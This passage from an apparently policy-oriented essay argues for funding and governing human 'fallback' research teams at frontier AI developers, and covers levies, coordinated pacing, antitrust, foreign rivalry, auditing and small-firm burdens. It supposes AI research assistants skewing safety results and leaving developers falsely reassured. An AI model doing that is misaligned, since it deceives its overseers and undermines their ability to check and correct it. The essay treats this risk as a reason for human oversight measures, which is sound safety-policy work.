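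The money could come from the companies. Gan notes that Charles Jones, whose estimate of how much to spend on AI risk appeared earlier, has also raised the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend roughly $90 billion a year on compute, so a 1% levy on that spending would raise about $900 million a year. A levy would also answer taxpayers who might fairly object to subsidising companies that hope to be worth $1 trillion each. Jensen and colleagues' warning about subsidies applies here too, because cheaper compute for one developer can make a race more dangerous. Paying every developer, and only for capacity that passes a test, would reduce this risk.

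A publicly funded fallback team could serve several developers at once. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing trust in their AI researchers, and their problems are unrelated. Two or more of them would need the team in only about 2% of the years with an emergency, so one team could serve them nearly as well as three. If their problems have a common cause, the saving disappears. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their 2026 incidents partly to their training environments, so emergencies may well happen at the same time.

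The budgets under discussion are also too small to maintain a fallback. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI. At the $1.6 million per person in the cost example, that would pay for about 50 researchers, with no compute for experiments and nothing left for the Center's other work. The money might be enough to run surprise exercises at the leading developers, which would probably be a better use of it. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the state would still have to fund and build it.

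Access is harder to arrange than money. A public team could not take over a developer's alignment research in a week if it had never seen the developer's code, models or training data. Some of the team's members would have to work inside each company in ordinary times, as METR's evaluators now do at Anthropic, and the team would need security good enough to protect several rivals' secrets. The team would have no shares in any of the companies and no release to defend, so its judgment about whether an AI researcher was still trustworthy would carry more weight than the developer's.

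### Slowing down together

Support for joint pacing grew quickly inside the industry in 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on "shared safety bars".

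In September, Amodei proposed slowing development and spending the extra time on safety research. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic had already argued that one company pausing alone would achieve much less. The AI Futures Project proposes more specific limits: minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, a monthly ceiling on risk, and limits on which models may do research. The limits on models would help a fallback most directly, because a developer that had to use a weaker model for research would depend less on its newest one, and its staff would know how to work without it.

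Pacing would also reduce the harm from losing an AI researcher, since a developer that needed three months to repair the damage wouldn't fall three months behind its rivals.

But slowing down doesn't replace a fallback, because the extra time is useful only if the research done in it is sound. If AI systems do most of that research and have been skewing the results, a year of pacing could leave developers falsely reassured, perhaps at several companies at once. A pacing agreement should therefore require developers to have people repeat some of the AI's experiments. It could also include a promise of mutual aid, like the arrangements under which American electricity companies send repair crews to one another after storms. A developer that lost trust in its AI researchers could borrow a model or a few researchers from a rival, on terms agreed beforehand.

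A full slowdown is much harder to agree on than a reserve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and many people stand to lose if it slows. They would give up far less under a 5% reserve in interruptible use, so the reserve is a sensible first agreement. Its inspections would also give developers and governments practice in checking one another before they tried to limit the speed of AI development.

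### Objections

**Competition law.** *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that US antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule engineers had adopted against competing on price, although they argued that such competition would endanger the public.

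An agreement to hold a reserve is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to pause, because each company can still release what it likes and set its own prices. The reserve would still take some compute off the market, so the companies would be wise to ask the Justice Department for its view first. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. A statute is the simplest answer, because companies that keep a reserve to comply with the law haven't agreed with each other to do so.

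**Foreign rivals.** The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is a serious objection to a long slowdown, but a weak one to a reserve that causes a three-day delay over 18 months. Even the one-third rule, with all the resources taken from capability research, would cause a delay of about 1.8 months in Gan's scenario, which assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up. The one-year figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and a rival that stole a leading model could close the gap much faster. If the American lead shrank to a month or two, it would still be longer than the delay from the reserve, but might not be longer than the delay from the one-third rule.

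Companies might do just enough to satisfy a friendly auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) makes this complaint about the White House accord and warns that without rules for the audit market, careless auditors will undercut careful ones.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects how honestly they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI rule could copy all three measures. A fallback is also easier to test than a safety culture, because the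 auditor can switch off the main AI system's access for a day and see whether the research continues.

**An advantage for large companies.** When Anthropic called for stricter rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. That concern is reasonable for a reserve with fixed costs. A team of 100 researchers costs $160 million a year. That is 0.8% of compute spending for the developer in the example, which spends $20 billion a year on compute, but 16% for one that spends $1 billion.

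The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. Anthropic would apply its proposed rules only to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. That would protect start-ups, but it wouldn't help the $1 billion developer much once it passed those thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse is also a warning about exemptions based on size. A small developer whose AI does nearly all its research may need a fallback more than a large one that still relies on people.

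A better rule would let the required team grow with the amount of research that the developer has handed to AI, and would let smaller companies meet the requirement by paying into a shared team. Smaller companies would also need to see the rule well in advance, because they need time to hire and train researchers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, August 2026) reported complaints about federal rules that smaller developers couldn't read.
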